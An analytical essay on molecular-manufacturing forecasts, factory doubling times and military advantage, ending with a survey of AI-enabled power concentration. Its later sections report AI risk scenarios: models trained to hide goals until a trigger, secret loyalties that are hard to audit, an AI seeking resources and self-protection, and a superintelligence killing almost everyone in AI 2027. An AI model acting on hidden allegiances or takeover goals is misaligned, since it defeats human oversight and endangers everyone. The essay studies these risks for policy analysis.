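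Ben Snodin gave a more cautious estimate in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, which he wrote in the early 2020s as a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities. He guessed that the field had come perhaps 10% of the way in 35 years. The first steps have few commercial uses, so companies have little reason to pay for them, and most researchers in relevant fields seemed never to have heard of the goal. His median estimate for the technology's arrival, assuming it is possible at all, was 2110.

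Snodin put the chance of its arriving by 2040 at 4 to 5%. He reached this figure by adding two scenarios. In the first, the technology arrives without help from transformative AI, by which he meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He gave this 1 to 2%. In the second, transformative AI comes first and speeds up the research:

- a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040
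- a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is physically possible
- a 40% chance that, if both are true, someone develops it between the arrival of the AI and 2040

Multiplying these gives about 3%. Snodin called the total "very made up" and invited readers to put in their own numbers. A reader who thinks transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, and changes nothing else, gets 12% from the second scenario alone. The 40% should probably rise too if the AI comes early, because more years would remain for the research. But AI cannot raise the answer above the chance that the machines are physically possible, which Snodin put at about half and called unstable.

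He was even more doubtful about the kind of factory that the military writers had in mind. He gave a 5 to 25% chance that the laws of nature and practical engineering allow a system of atomically precise machinery that makes its own weight in goods within three days, at no more than $1,000 a kilogram. His higher figure covers a wider range of technologies with similar powers, including some that rely less on stiff mechanical parts.

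The Ottawa results slightly complicate Snodin's view. He did not think microscopes were the most promising approach, but he allowed that the technical work might turn out to be far easier than it seemed, and he thought quick progress with microscopes was perhaps the most likely way for that to happen. Going from single transfers to patterns of eighteen atoms is progress, but it is not yet fast enough to change an estimate measured in decades.

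Missed dates count against Phoenix's forecasts but not against Gubrud's claim about states that already have the mature technology. That claim could be true even if the first nanofactory appeared in 2110. If a physical obstacle prevented any set of reliable reactions from ever building a complete factory, both the forecasts and Gubrud's conditional warning would fail, because states would never have the mature technology. Neither Smalley nor the National Research Council established that such an obstacle exists.

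Slow progress may make the warnings less urgent without making them false. Snodin expected many years of visible work before the technology matured, and thought informed people would probably notice even a secret project because the relevant scientists would stop publishing. Phoenix had told GiveWell that such a project might go unnoticed. Snodin's view seems more plausible for an industry-scale project than for a small team that has never published much.

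### Weapons that have not appeared

Kosal, who teaches international affairs at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote in her 2014 report that a new class of nanotechnology weapons able to alter the geopolitical landscape "remains to be realized". The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency supported the work, so her readers had good reason to want early warning of such weapons.

She developed eight variables for describing a country's nanotechnology effort, then tested and revised them on one country, Russia. Some concerned purpose, such as whether the research served attack or defence and whether military needs or scientific curiosity drove it. Others concerned organization, such as whether the money was public or private, whether the work was open or secret, and how long its institutions were likely to last. She hoped analysts would eventually use the same variables to compare countries.

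This is a sensible way to study how governments organize research, but it is not a search for assemblers. One country is also a small sample, though Kosal carried out similar reviews of China and the European Union. Her remark about the absence of weapons is best read as a description of the field in 2014, and few informed people would have disputed it.

The nanotechnology in practical use by then consisted of better materials, electronics, optics, medicines, fabrics and protective coatings. Military programmes pursued much the same things. The US Army's best-known effort, the Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies, opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2002 to develop lighter and more protective equipment for soldiers. Such equipment may save many lives, but it does not let a government rapidly multiply its army.

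The absence of revolutionary weapons is therefore good evidence against the expectation that nanotechnology in general would produce them. It is very weak evidence about molecular manufacturing, since hardly any of the money went into it. Kosal's report obscures this distinction by judging the whole field against Admiral Jeremiah's claim and noting that the field has fallen short.

Kosal also doubted that one state could keep such a technology to itself. She wrote that news of discoveries now spreads so quickly that sole ownership of a technology is no longer enough and may be impossible. In her view, seeing what a technology is good for and being determined to use it matter far more than having access to it. Her argument fits published research better than it fits a company that keeps its data private. Even a rival that caught up in six months would be very late if the leader's factories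 doubled every few hours.

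## Whether a head start in production would win a war

Drexler claimed in 1986 that with fast replicators, a one-day lag could be fatal. Whether a day matters depends on how quickly the machines copy themselves, and engineers have proposed copying times from a few minutes to more than a day.

### The size of a lead and its length

Suppose two states have identical weapon designs, resources and factories. The factories double every T, and the follower begins L later than the leader. The leader stays ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T) for as long as both keep doubling, according to Gubrud's rule of thumb in *Nanotechnology and International Security*.

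Once the leader runs out of energy, land or raw materials, the ratio halves with every doubling time T, and the follower catches up after a time equal to the head start L. The size of the lead therefore depends on both L and T, but how long the follower takes to catch up depends only on L. If a state started an hour early, an undisturbed rival would match it an hour after it reached full strength, however fast its machines were.

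A one-kilogram factory would need about 40 doublings to reach a limit of 10^12 kilograms, or a billion tonnes, which is about half of the world's annual steel output. With Gubrud's machines, which double every fifteen minutes, the leader would get there in ten hours. A follower that started an hour late would be outnumbered 16 to 1, and one that started a day late would begin fourteen hours after the leader had finished. If the machines doubled once a day, the leader would need forty days, and a one-day lead would make it only twice as strong as the follower.

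A two-to-one advantage may still be enough to win a battle. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple model of combat in which all the units on each side can fire at the other, and fighting strength grows with the square of numbers. In that model, a force that fights an opponent of equal quality and half its size destroys it and loses only about 13% of its own numbers. But a state that loses such a battle still has its territory, its surviving factories and any missiles it has hidden.

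The calculation also leaves out the weapons that both states already have. After 26 doublings, everything the leader has made would weigh about 67,000 tonnes, less than one large aircraft carrier, so older forces would matter more than new ones for most of the race. With daily doubling, this period would last nearly four weeks, and a rival with missiles could attack the leader's factories at any point during it.

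Gubrud thought it unrealistic to assume equal machines, and small differences between them matter a great deal. A state whose machines take 10% longer to copy themselves falls behind by about 12 to 1 over the leader's 40 doublings, even if both start together. If the leader's machines double daily, that is a much worse handicap than starting a day late. A follower that started two days late with machines that double every 0.9 days would catch that leader on the twentieth day. The first state to start might therefore lose to one that spent a little longer improving its design.

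### How fast the factories might double

Fifteen minutes is at the fast end of the range. According to Freitas and Merkle, Drexler's 1992 factory would weigh about a kilogram, the same as its hourly output, so it could copy itself in about an hour if it could make all its own parts.

Phoenix estimated that one production run of his nanofactory would take three hours, a figure he called "plausible, though not defensible". A run makes about four kilograms of product, but the factory weighs roughly nine, and copying it requires an extra run to allow for radiation damage. He therefore expected a copy to take three or four runs, or 9 to 12 hours. Ralph Merkle had told him that the mechanisms might move fast enough for a fifteen-minute run, but Phoenix thought this might be too optimistic.

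The slowest design is in J. Storrs Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems*. His simple system needs 10^11 steps to copy itself, which takes about 28 hours. It would need 60 generations, or 69 days, before it could make objects large enough to see and handle. Hall thought specialized mills could do the basic operations with a tenth of the complexity of a robot arm, so later systems might be faster.

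| Doubling time | Whose machines | Time for 40 doublings | Leader's advantage if its rival starts a day late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Gubrud's fast replicators | 10 hours | The leader has finished before its rival starts |
| 1 hour | Drexler's 1992 factory, as Freitas and Merkle describe it | 40 hours | About 17 million to 1 |
| 9 to 12 hours | Phoenix's nanofactory | 15 to 20 days | Between 4 and 6 to 1 |
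| 28 hours | Hall's simple system | 46 days | Slightly less than 2 to 1 |

If nothing interrupts the doubling, Drexler was right about machines that copy themselves in an hour or less. With Phoenix's factory, a one-day lead would give roughly the few-to-one advantage that Gubrud thought might be enough for a successful surprise attack. With Hall's system, a government that fell a day behind would be worse off but not doomed.

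### Power, heat and raw materials

Something would interrupt the doubling, probably a shortage of power. The final doubling adds 5 × 10^11 kilograms, as much as all the previous ones together. The energy needed to make each kilogram is uncertain by a factor of more than 100,000.

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) takes its main figure for the energy needed for manufacturing, 100 megajoules per kilogram, from Drexler. The figure applies to carbon-rich products made by methods that engineers can readily imagine, with little effort to save energy. Drexler also thought that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory if nearly every step were reversible, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this. Phoenix used 500 megajoules (140 kilowatt-hours) per kilogram. An early assembler would need far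 more energy. Freitas and Merkle calculated that their own first-generation design would need 3,800 to 15,000 megajoules per kilogram.

Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* put the world's energy use in 1998 at 1.2 × 10^13 watts. It is now roughly 2 × 10^13 watts, and the table gives the power needed for the last doubling as a multiple of this current figure.

| Energy per kilogram | Basis | Last doubling in 15 minutes | Last doubling in a day |
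|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 megajoules | Drexler's theoretical minimum | 3 times world energy use | 3% of world energy use |
| 100 megajoules | Drexler's ordinary estimate | 2,800 times | 29 times |
| 500 megajoules | Phoenix's nanofactory | 14,000 times | 145 times |
| 3,800 to 15,000 megajoules | Freitas and Merkle's first assembler | 100,000 to 400,000 times | 1,100 to 4,300 times |

At 100 megajoules per kilogram, the last fifteen-minute doubling would need 5.6 × 10^16 watts, nearly a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Phoenix estimated that a square mile of desert receives an average of 500 megawatts of sunlight and that a collector could convert about half of it. At that rate, the leader would need about 220 million square miles of collectors, more than the surface of the planet.

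A state's factories would therefore stop doubling long before they weighed a billion tonnes. American power stations generate about half a trillion watts on average. If a government used all of that power, and each kilogram of machinery took 100 megajoules to make, it could make five tonnes a second. Machines that double every fifteen minutes would reach that limit after about five and a half hours, when their combined weight was some 4,000 tonnes. After that, they would add the same weight every hour instead of doubling.

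An hour's lead then amounts to 18,000 tonnes of equipment, and after a day of steady production the leader is only about 4% ahead. A day's lead is still formidable, because the leader would have about 340,000 tonnes of new equipment when its rival had a one-kilogram factory. Drexler's claim still holds for fast machines, although the advantage is far smaller than the formula implies.

To grow further, the factories would have to build their own power supply, such as the solar collectors that Phoenix expected to generate the energy used to make them within days. If that takes three days, and all the energy goes into making more collectors, the power supply doubles about every two days, and a state one day ahead has about 40% more electricity than its rival. The fifteen-minute machines would then be idle most of the time for lack of electricity. The power supply doubles more slowly if some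 of the energy goes into weapons.

The factories would also have to get rid of heat. Phoenix's design, a box about a metre across, would give off 200 kilowatts, as much as a hundred electric kettles, while making four kilograms of product. He planned to cool it with a fluid containing tiny capsules of ice. Cooling would be much harder at the scale of a country. If a state the size of the United States released 5.6 × 10^16 watts, the heat would average about 5,600 watts per square metre of its territory, several times the strength of the midday sun.

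Freitas studied the same limit for machines that eat the biosphere. He assumed that they copied themselves in 100 seconds, used 100 megajoules per kilogram, and kept the Earth's average temperature at or below 300 kelvin (27 °C). Heat would begin to slow them when their total mass reached about 5 × 10^10 kilograms, and each doubling would then take twice as long as the one before. Running the machines faster would also make them less reliable. Freitas gave the example of a tiny force sensor that misreads 0.2% of the time at 300 kelvin and 3% of the time at 500 kelvin.

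His conclusion that faster replicators are easier to detect applies to factories too. If a state built an arsenal in hours, infrared satellites overhead would detect the heat. Its rivals might not know what it was making, but they would know that something had started, so the head start would be hard to keep secret for long.

Raw materials would probably be a smaller obstacle. Freitas compared three published designs for molecular machines and found that they were 3.65% to 7.98% sulphur by weight. A billion tonnes of such machines would need up to 80 million tonnes of sulphur, about what the world produces in a year. Machines that had to gather sulphur from living matter and soil might take up to 41 times as long to copy themselves. Phoenix's factory avoids most of this problem because it consists almost entirely of carbon and hydrogen, which are plentiful. Moving the material might still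 be slow. Freitas pointed out that if a population of replicators can grow only at its edges, it does not keep doubling at a constant rate.

### Turning factories into a usable force

The leader would first need a complete factory, and Phoenix estimated how long it would take to build one from a single assembler. Each system would make another with twice the capacity, through nearly sixty enlargements and 250 to 300 production runs. At three hours a run, he put the minimum at about 40 days if every design worked the first time, which seems unlikely. A single faulty part that took a week to redesign would delay the leader by more than the one-day lag that worried Drexler.

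A state can shorten this period by designing and simulating the machines beforehand. Gubrud thought the world would have a better chance to absorb the implications of assemblers if they came early. If they came late, after years of progress in design and computing, the step from breakthrough to full deployment would more likely be too fast to control. A follower could also save time by stealing. Gubrud expected each side to try to capture and analyse the other's hardware, and a stolen factory would save the follower the whole 40 days.

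Each government would then have to decide when to stop copying factories and start making weapons. Suppose a factory can make its own weight in factories or weapons in one doubling time. A state that knows when war will start does best to copy factories until the last moment and then switch them all to weapons, but one that fears an attack at any time must make some weapons throughout.

If the cautious state puts half its output into weapons, its stock of factories grows by half in each period instead of doubling. After ten periods it has 58 times its original stock, while the state that made only factories has 1,024 times. If that state then switches to weapons, one period later it has about twelve times as many weapons as its cautious rival. Both states began at the same time with the same machines, so the advantage comes entirely from choosing when to attack. However, the attacker would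 have only its older weapons for protection until the last period, and a rival that saw this could strike first.

Even a finished weapon has to reach its target. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour, but a fast warship needs about six days to cross the Pacific, and better factories do not shorten the distance. The leader must build, deploy and strike before its lead runs out. An hour's lead would be useful for missiles, for weapons in orbit, or for the forces that Gubrud imagined already mixed together at sea, but an invasion would need a lead of weeks.

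### Ordinary factories run by machines

Nobody has a nanofactory, but researchers have recently asked how fast ordinary industry could double if AI and robots did all the work. Gubrud anticipated the question in 1997, when he noted that a fully automated production system could copy itself, though he expected conventional factories to take much longer than molecular ones to make each copy.

The most concrete estimate of how fast industry could grow comes from a series of essays on the "AI industrial explosion". It uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. If labour costs nothing, the economy can put much more of its output into making new machines. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, interviewed the physicist who wrote the series. The interview, *How fast is post AGI growth*, reports that industry would double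 roughly once a year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* explains that no economy can keep growing faster than its slowest essential sector allows. Each sector's growth is limited by its payback time, the time its equipment needs to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. The paper's estimates use American data from 2017 and assume that robots and computers replace workers and that factories run at emergency levels. The solar collectors that would power nanofactories set a similar limit, because a fabricator that can copy itself in minutes does not help much if its power supply has a payback time of days.

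Other estimates are much faster. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week and how far natural resources would limit it. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots reproduce without them, and finally atomically precise manufacturing takes over. They also ask whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world.

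A head start in production could win a war if other countries' output stood still. A country with a quarter of the world's industrial output would overtake all the others combined after about 1.6 doublings, which would take about nineteen months if its output doubled every year, or eleven days if it doubled every week. If the others were also growing, the result would again depend on how far they lagged. With annual doubling, a one-day lag would put a country about 0.2% behind, and a one-year lag would put it behind by two to one. With weekly doubling, a three-month lag would put it behind by more than 8,000 to 1.

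Present production is nowhere near these speeds. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* found that robot output had been doubling about every three years, on average across types. Output of humanoid robots was doubling every six months, but from only about 16,000 in 2025. At that pace, manufacturers would be making about 500,000 a year after two and a half years. Epoch AI expected a shortage of precision gearboxes to delay further growth at that point until suppliers expanded. People still build most of these machines, so the figures do not measure how fast robots could build robots. But the expected shortage suggests that one hard-to-make component can delay a whole industry, and a nanofactory would also contain such components.

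### Whether production can defeat nuclear weapons

A follower with nuclear weapons can threaten to destroy the leader's cities, so it does not need to match the leader's factories. Gubrud described several ways molecular manufacturing might remove that threat, but he doubted that any state would have a large enough lead to use them.

The leading state might use machines to dig deep tunnels to shelter its people, perhaps after tiny devices had cut neat cracks in the rock. Other devices would help absorb the shock of an explosion, and sealed life-support systems would keep out fallout. The shelters could hold the whole population, spread out so that an enemy had no obvious target, and a new transport system could empty the cities in a few hours. Gubrud thought that a state might build all this within days during a crisis. Doing so would alarm every rival, but a country without nuclear weapons,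 such as Japan, might feel free to build shelters at any time, and others might then copy it.

Digging the shelters in days seems optimistic. Giving 330 million people ten cubic metres each would mean removing about nine billion tonnes of rock, roughly the weight of all the coal mined worldwide in a year. The shelters would not save the cities, so they would weaken deterrence only if the leading state's government was willing to lose its cities, perhaps because it expected its factories to rebuild them.

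Interceptors could also protect the cities. Gubrud accepted that the attacker has a basic advantage, because one warhead that gets through can do unacceptable damage, and attackers can set warheads to explode when hit, clearing a path for the rest. But assemblers could make small, capable interceptors in almost any number, and he expected a large and varied mass of them to destroy much of a limited attack.

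A missile defence would need variety as well as large numbers of interceptors. The United States and Russia each deployed about 1,500 strategic warheads under the New START treaty. A defence that stopped 99% of one country's warheads would let 15 through. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, it would have to keep each warhead's chance of getting through below about one in 14,000. Five interceptors per warhead, each with a 90% chance of success, would do better than that if their failures were unrelated, and a nanofactory could easily make the 7,500 interceptors required. But a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool four more of the same kind. Cheap production makes it easy to add interceptors, but making their failures independent is much harder. Drexler's missile shield, one of his active shields, would face the same problem.

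Sabotage might make interception unnecessary. The insect-sized devices Gubrud describes could swarm over an enemy's weapons at an agreed moment or quietly disable them beforehand. Governments have usually tolerated spying in peacetime, so a state that found such devices might not know whether it was at war, and the discovery might be its last warning. The swarms of sensors he describes would also expose missile submarines, whose weapons are now the hardest to destroy.

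He thought that an advanced power could combine these methods to disarm even the United States of his day without fear of retaliation. But the combination would have to work the first time. If the saboteurs missed 2% of 1,500 warheads, the interceptors would have to stop all thirty that remained. The attacker could test each device on its own weapons, but it could not rehearse the operation on the enemy's weapons without revealing itself.

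Gubrud also wrote that a threatened state could hide its weapons better, design new missiles to penetrate the defences, and build many more weapons. By his count, the world had manufactured about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945 without straining the nuclear powers to their limits. He thought that China or India could reach tens of thousands of warheads within about a decade using ordinary industry, and that a state with the resources of the United States could reach hundreds of thousands. With assemblers, the number could rise into the millions.

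These responses work at different speeds. A decade of warhead production can counter a rival that is slowly gaining ground, but it is too slow against one that can build shelters and interceptors within weeks. A state without nanofactories would have to rely on faster measures, such as dispersing its existing weapons, putting them on alert, or threatening to fire them before it lost them. Forces on alert are harder to disarm but more likely to start a war by mistake.

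Radiation would help the weaker side. Gubrud expected molecular machines, especially early ones, to be unusually sensitive to it, and thought that hardening them would greatly reduce their performance. Phoenix's calculations support his concern about sensitivity. Using Drexler's estimate for ordinary background radiation, Phoenix found that a cube of unprotected machinery five thousandths of a millimetre across had a 98% chance of failing within a year. His factory survives because it contains spare parts, which add about 60% to the mass of its fabricators. Those spares might be useless near a nuclear explosion or under heavy fallout. Gubrud feared that states would exploit this weakness by building radiological weapons that could contaminate whole regions, harming both machines and people.

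He expected nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until molecular machines were very refined, which would limit what the first state to build them could do. Its early factories would be slow and easily damaged by radiation, would need a lot of power, and would be visible from space if run hard. To overcome a large nuclear arsenal, the state would have to improve its factories faster than its rivals could catch up.

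### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

Even if the leading state could win, Gubrud expected it to hesitate. The best historical test is the period after the Second World War, when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

The United States did not use that monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, on terms that the Soviet government rejected. When Soviet forces blockaded the western sectors of Berlin in 1948, President Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning but supplied the city by air. The monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

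This restraint is encouraging, but the Americans would have faced a long and terrible war, so it does not show that a government would decline a war it could win quickly. They had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and they needed days to assemble each one. In 1949 a committee of American officers studied the planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities and concluded that it would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army might meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe.

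The Americans also thought they had more time. US intelligence had given 1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so in any given month there seemed to be little need to act. A government with fast nanofactories might instead know that its lead would disappear within weeks. It might also have fewer moral qualms about attacking, since disabling missiles in their silos with insect-sized machines would seem much less like murder than burning cities.

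The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when the Soviets had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. A leader in molecular manufacturing might face several nuclear powers, which would give it more reason for restraint. However, four years of restraint by one democracy at peace are weak evidence of how a dictatorship would have behaved, and even weaker evidence of how a country already at war would. The United States, while at war with Japan, destroyed Hiroshima three weeks after testing its first bomb on 16 July 1945.

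### When a head start leads to dominance

A head start would produce dominance only if it lasted for many doubling times and for longer than the leader needed to make its weapons, deploy them and strike. Machines that double in number every hour could become numerous enough within a day if they had enough power. If the factories have to build their own solar collectors and double every two days, a month's lead would give an advantage of more than 30,000 to 1. This is a more believable route to dominance than Drexler's single day. The leader would still need a reliable way to disable nuclear weapons without ever having practised on them, and a government willing to try.

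It takes less to make a rivalry unstable than to win a war. A lead of two or three doubling times is enough if the rivals believe a surprise attack would succeed, and even states that start production together have reason to fear whichever one chooses when to attack. Their nuclear forces need only look vulnerable, because a government that thinks its missiles may be useless next week has a motive to fire them now, even if its rival's saboteurs would have failed. Gubrud's scenario therefore depends on fewer technical successes than Drexler's, which makes it more plausible.

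Neither outcome is likely if factories take months or years to double and rivals can watch them do it. A government that started a few weeks late would lose little and have time to respond. Even if production is fast, rivals' secure nuclear forces could prevent both outcomes. The leader might be many times richer and have far more weapons, but it could not dictate terms without risking its own cities.

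## Concentration of power as a reason to treat AI as an exception

Most recent warnings that one government or company could overpower everyone else concern artificial intelligence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is one of the more unusual people to give this warning because he is enthusiastic about nearly every other technology. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he makes an exception of AI mainly because it might kill everyone or let a few people rule everyone else for ever.

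### An optimist's exception

Buterin judges technology by its results. People in rich and poor countries alike live far longer than they did a century ago. Both world wars show up as drops on a chart of life expectancy, but the gains from food, sanitation and medicine are far larger. He therefore thinks delaying technology by even ten years does great harm. Later inventions have often repaired the harm done by earlier ones, as with smog and the ozone layer, though only because people set out to repair it.

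Buterin polled people online about a technology too dangerous for everyone to have, asking whether they would rather see it monopolized or delayed for ten years. On three platforms, and with three different possible monopolists, they voted overwhelmingly for delay. Buterin was surprised, and worried that people were forgetting the downsides of delay.

Buterin calls his programme d/acc. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. The name is a reply to e/acc, or effective accelerationism, whose supporters want to speed up technology in general. Buterin would speed up vaccines, air filters and secure software ahead of weapons, and favour tools that people can run themselves. He is wary of enthusiasm for military technology because it rests on the assumption that the strongest power will reliably be on the right side.

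Buterin's argument about extinction starts from the claim that AI is a new kind of mind that may overtake human intelligence. An AI with almost any goal could pursue it better with more resources and fewer threats to its own safety. People use resources and might threaten the AI, and nobody knows how to make an AI that would still care about them in unfamiliar situations. Buterin admits that this is speculative. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave, on average, a 5 to 10% chance that AI would kill everyone.

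He also doubts that people would have much to do in a world run by friendly superintelligent machines, and expects people to end up as pets. The machines hold the power in that future, as they do in the extinction scenario, whereas his argument about concentration of power concerns people who hold power through machines.

Buterin's argument begins with a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". The ruler of a large empire had to delegate to local officials, who diluted his orders, and he could not pay attention to everyone. His opponents could usually find somewhere to regroup. Modern transport had made distance less of an obstacle by the 1940s, and Buterin thinks AI may remove the limit on attention. He notes that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that similar methods would let 500 politicians, or even a board of five, keep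 "an iron fist over an entire country".

Reducing one of these dangers can increase the other. An AI that always did what its owner wanted would remove much of the risk that a disobedient machine causes human extinction, but it would also carry out a dictator's orders exactly. A single cautious project with no competitors to hurry it may be the safest way to build a machine that nobody fully understands, but its directors would also have no rival to restrain them.

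### Buterin's later proposals

In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) considered what governments should do if superintelligence is close. Bitcoinist quotes his warning that the world might "fall into an irreversible trap" if people merely sped up good technologies. Buterin compared the kind of defence he wanted to democratic Switzerland, or to Zomia, the Southeast Asian highlands where people long lived largely beyond the reach of states. He contrasted it with the lords and castles of feudal Europe, where a castle protected the people inside it but also made them depend on its lord.

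His first proposal was legal liability for harm done with AI. If that proved too weak, he wanted a "soft pause" button that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a fresh permission every week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so the bodies could not switch off only one country's machines. This cleverly limits the bodies' power, although together they could still halt much of the world's AI industry.

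Buterin gave his clearest account of why leads matter in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its worse ending, one superintelligent system spreads a dozen engineered diseases in 2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin objected that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

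He guessed that better air might cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so a cut that large would be enough to stop it from spreading, but a tenfold cut, the lower end of his range, would not. He conceded that a biological war waged by an AI would still be extremely dangerous, but thought a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter it.

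All this assumes that the second-strongest AI is not far behind and that the strongest does not already control everyone's police, computers and news. Buterin wrote that "defense is unrealistic precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". He concluded that racing to put a well-meaning company or country in front might make people less safe, because nobody could resist if its AI went wrong. He still wanted to slow superintelligence down, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He considered people close to the military the main source of risk and insisted that the treaty should not exempt them.

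According to Unchained, he has since objected to treating AI as a sprint towards artificial general intelligence and called for systems that people could run privately on their own devices. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration* (2026), he debated AI progress and concentrated power with Guillaume Verdon, a founder of e/acc.

### How AI could free rulers from other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and they can refuse to cooperate. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Buterin credits people in similar positions with preventing nuclear wars and opening the Berlin Wall. Robots would remove this check. He imagines a dictator who takes offence at something online in the evening and has an invasion force across the border by midnight. Drexler made a similar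 point in 1986, warning that a state with assemblers and advanced AI could do without its people.

AI could also greatly reduce the number of people needed for surveillance. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 people in the country, and still could not listen to everyone. Software that understands speech could do most of the listening. A ruler would still need someone to make the arrests, so surveillance is much more dangerous when machines do the policing too.

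Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI systems, and rising costs or a government takeover could reduce that number further. A handful of executives or officials might then decide who can use those systems and what instructions those systems follow.

Finally, AI may speed up its own development. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin argued that growth faster than exponential would widen a small lead. As with self-copying factories, a fixed delay puts a follower further behind when the doubling time is shorter, and with AI the doubling time would keep shrinking. If some capability doubles every year, a company three months behind has about 84% of the leader's. If AI speeds up research until the doubling time is six weeks, the same delay leaves it with about a quarter.

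Self-improvement matters most to this argument because it could turn a small lead into a large one, but it is also the least certain part. The other changes would increase a ruler's power even if AI stopped improving soon after it could replace soldiers and officials.

### Seizing power within a state

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives the fullest account of the danger inside a country. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can replace soldiers. It describes three ways a few people could use such systems to take over, even in an established democracy.

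The simplest way to concentrate power with AI is to make the machines openly loyal to a leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The designers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody says clearly which comes first. Some of the robots' behaviour in a constitutional crisis would then depend on this unresolved question. A president could reach this position without planning a coup, by asking for machines that follow orders.

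An AI's loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive who has replaced most of a company's engineers with obedient AI could order it to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which could pass it on to its successors until some of them controlled military equipment. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until a particular signal appears, although this is far from taking over an army. Forethought expects the deception to be hard to detect if the company knows much more about AI than the inspectors do.

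The remaining route to concentrated power is exclusive access to the best AI systems. Forethought estimates that AI companies could run one to ten billion copies of their systems by 2030, if each copy were as efficient as a human brain. Working around the clock, the copies would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. One person who controlled them could have them design weapons, hack into the army's existing robots, or look for weaknesses in a constitution. The estimate depends heavily on the efficiency assumption, but even a much smaller number of copies would exceed the staff of any intelligence agency.

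A coup needs far fewer forces than a war. Plotters have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. According to Epoch AI, about 16,000 humanoid robots were made in 2025, or roughly one for every eighty members of the US armed forces. That is far too few to replace an army but more than enough to fill several battalions, although the robots cannot yet do a soldier's job.

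Forethought recommends rules against helping with coups, independent audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing advanced systems among several institutions. It also wants governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and to ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could abolish many of these protections. They may still help by making a coup look difficult before anyone seriously considers it. It is also much easier to persuade politicians to adopt limits while none of them knows who will benefit than to persuade a president who already commands military robots.

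Forethought adds that AI might give the leading country extreme dominance over all the others. If so, people who seized power there could then control the rest of the world.

### Dominance between states and the sabotage it may provoke

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang examined rivalry between countries in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They thought a state with the only superintelligence might have an advantage like that of the Spanish conquerors over the Aztecs. Such a state could keep inventing new weapons, and might find ways to expose submarines or defeat nuclear missiles.

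They expected rivals to act before this happened. If a project approaches superintelligence and keeps control of it, the other states may lose their independence, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. A rival has reason to stop the project either way.

Hendrycks and his co-authors called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A rival would first spy on the project and could then quietly corrupt its software or damage its equipment. If that failed, it could attack the data centres or their power stations with computer viruses and, eventually, missiles. Governments that expected this would not try for a monopoly. The three authors wanted states to make the threat clear in advance and build data centres away from cities. They opposed a secret national crash programme partly because China would notice it, much as Drexler had expected the Soviet leadership to discover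 a secret assembler project.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests, because a government with hidden submarines can retaliate after an attack, while one that hopes to sabotage a superintelligence project has to act before the project succeeds and may not know how long it has. That is close to crisis instability, since each side is safer if it moves early. The state facing sabotage would also have good reason to spread out and protect its computers and to finish quickly.

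Data centres are easy to find because the largest use as much electricity as a city, but it is much harder to see what their computers are doing. A company could use the same building to answer customers' questions one week and to improve its own AI the next. A rival might therefore sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Early, limited sabotage seems a plausible way to delay a monopoly, but lasting peace probably could not rest on it.

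### How long a lead lasts

Leads in AI have so far been brief. First place on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests, changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader kept it for about seven weeks. Models that anyone can download were about four months behind the best.

This is strong evidence that no company has yet made its lead last. It also supports Buterin's hope that a second-strongest AI will be available for defence. A leader that could not stay ahead for two months would have trouble subduing a large country by force.

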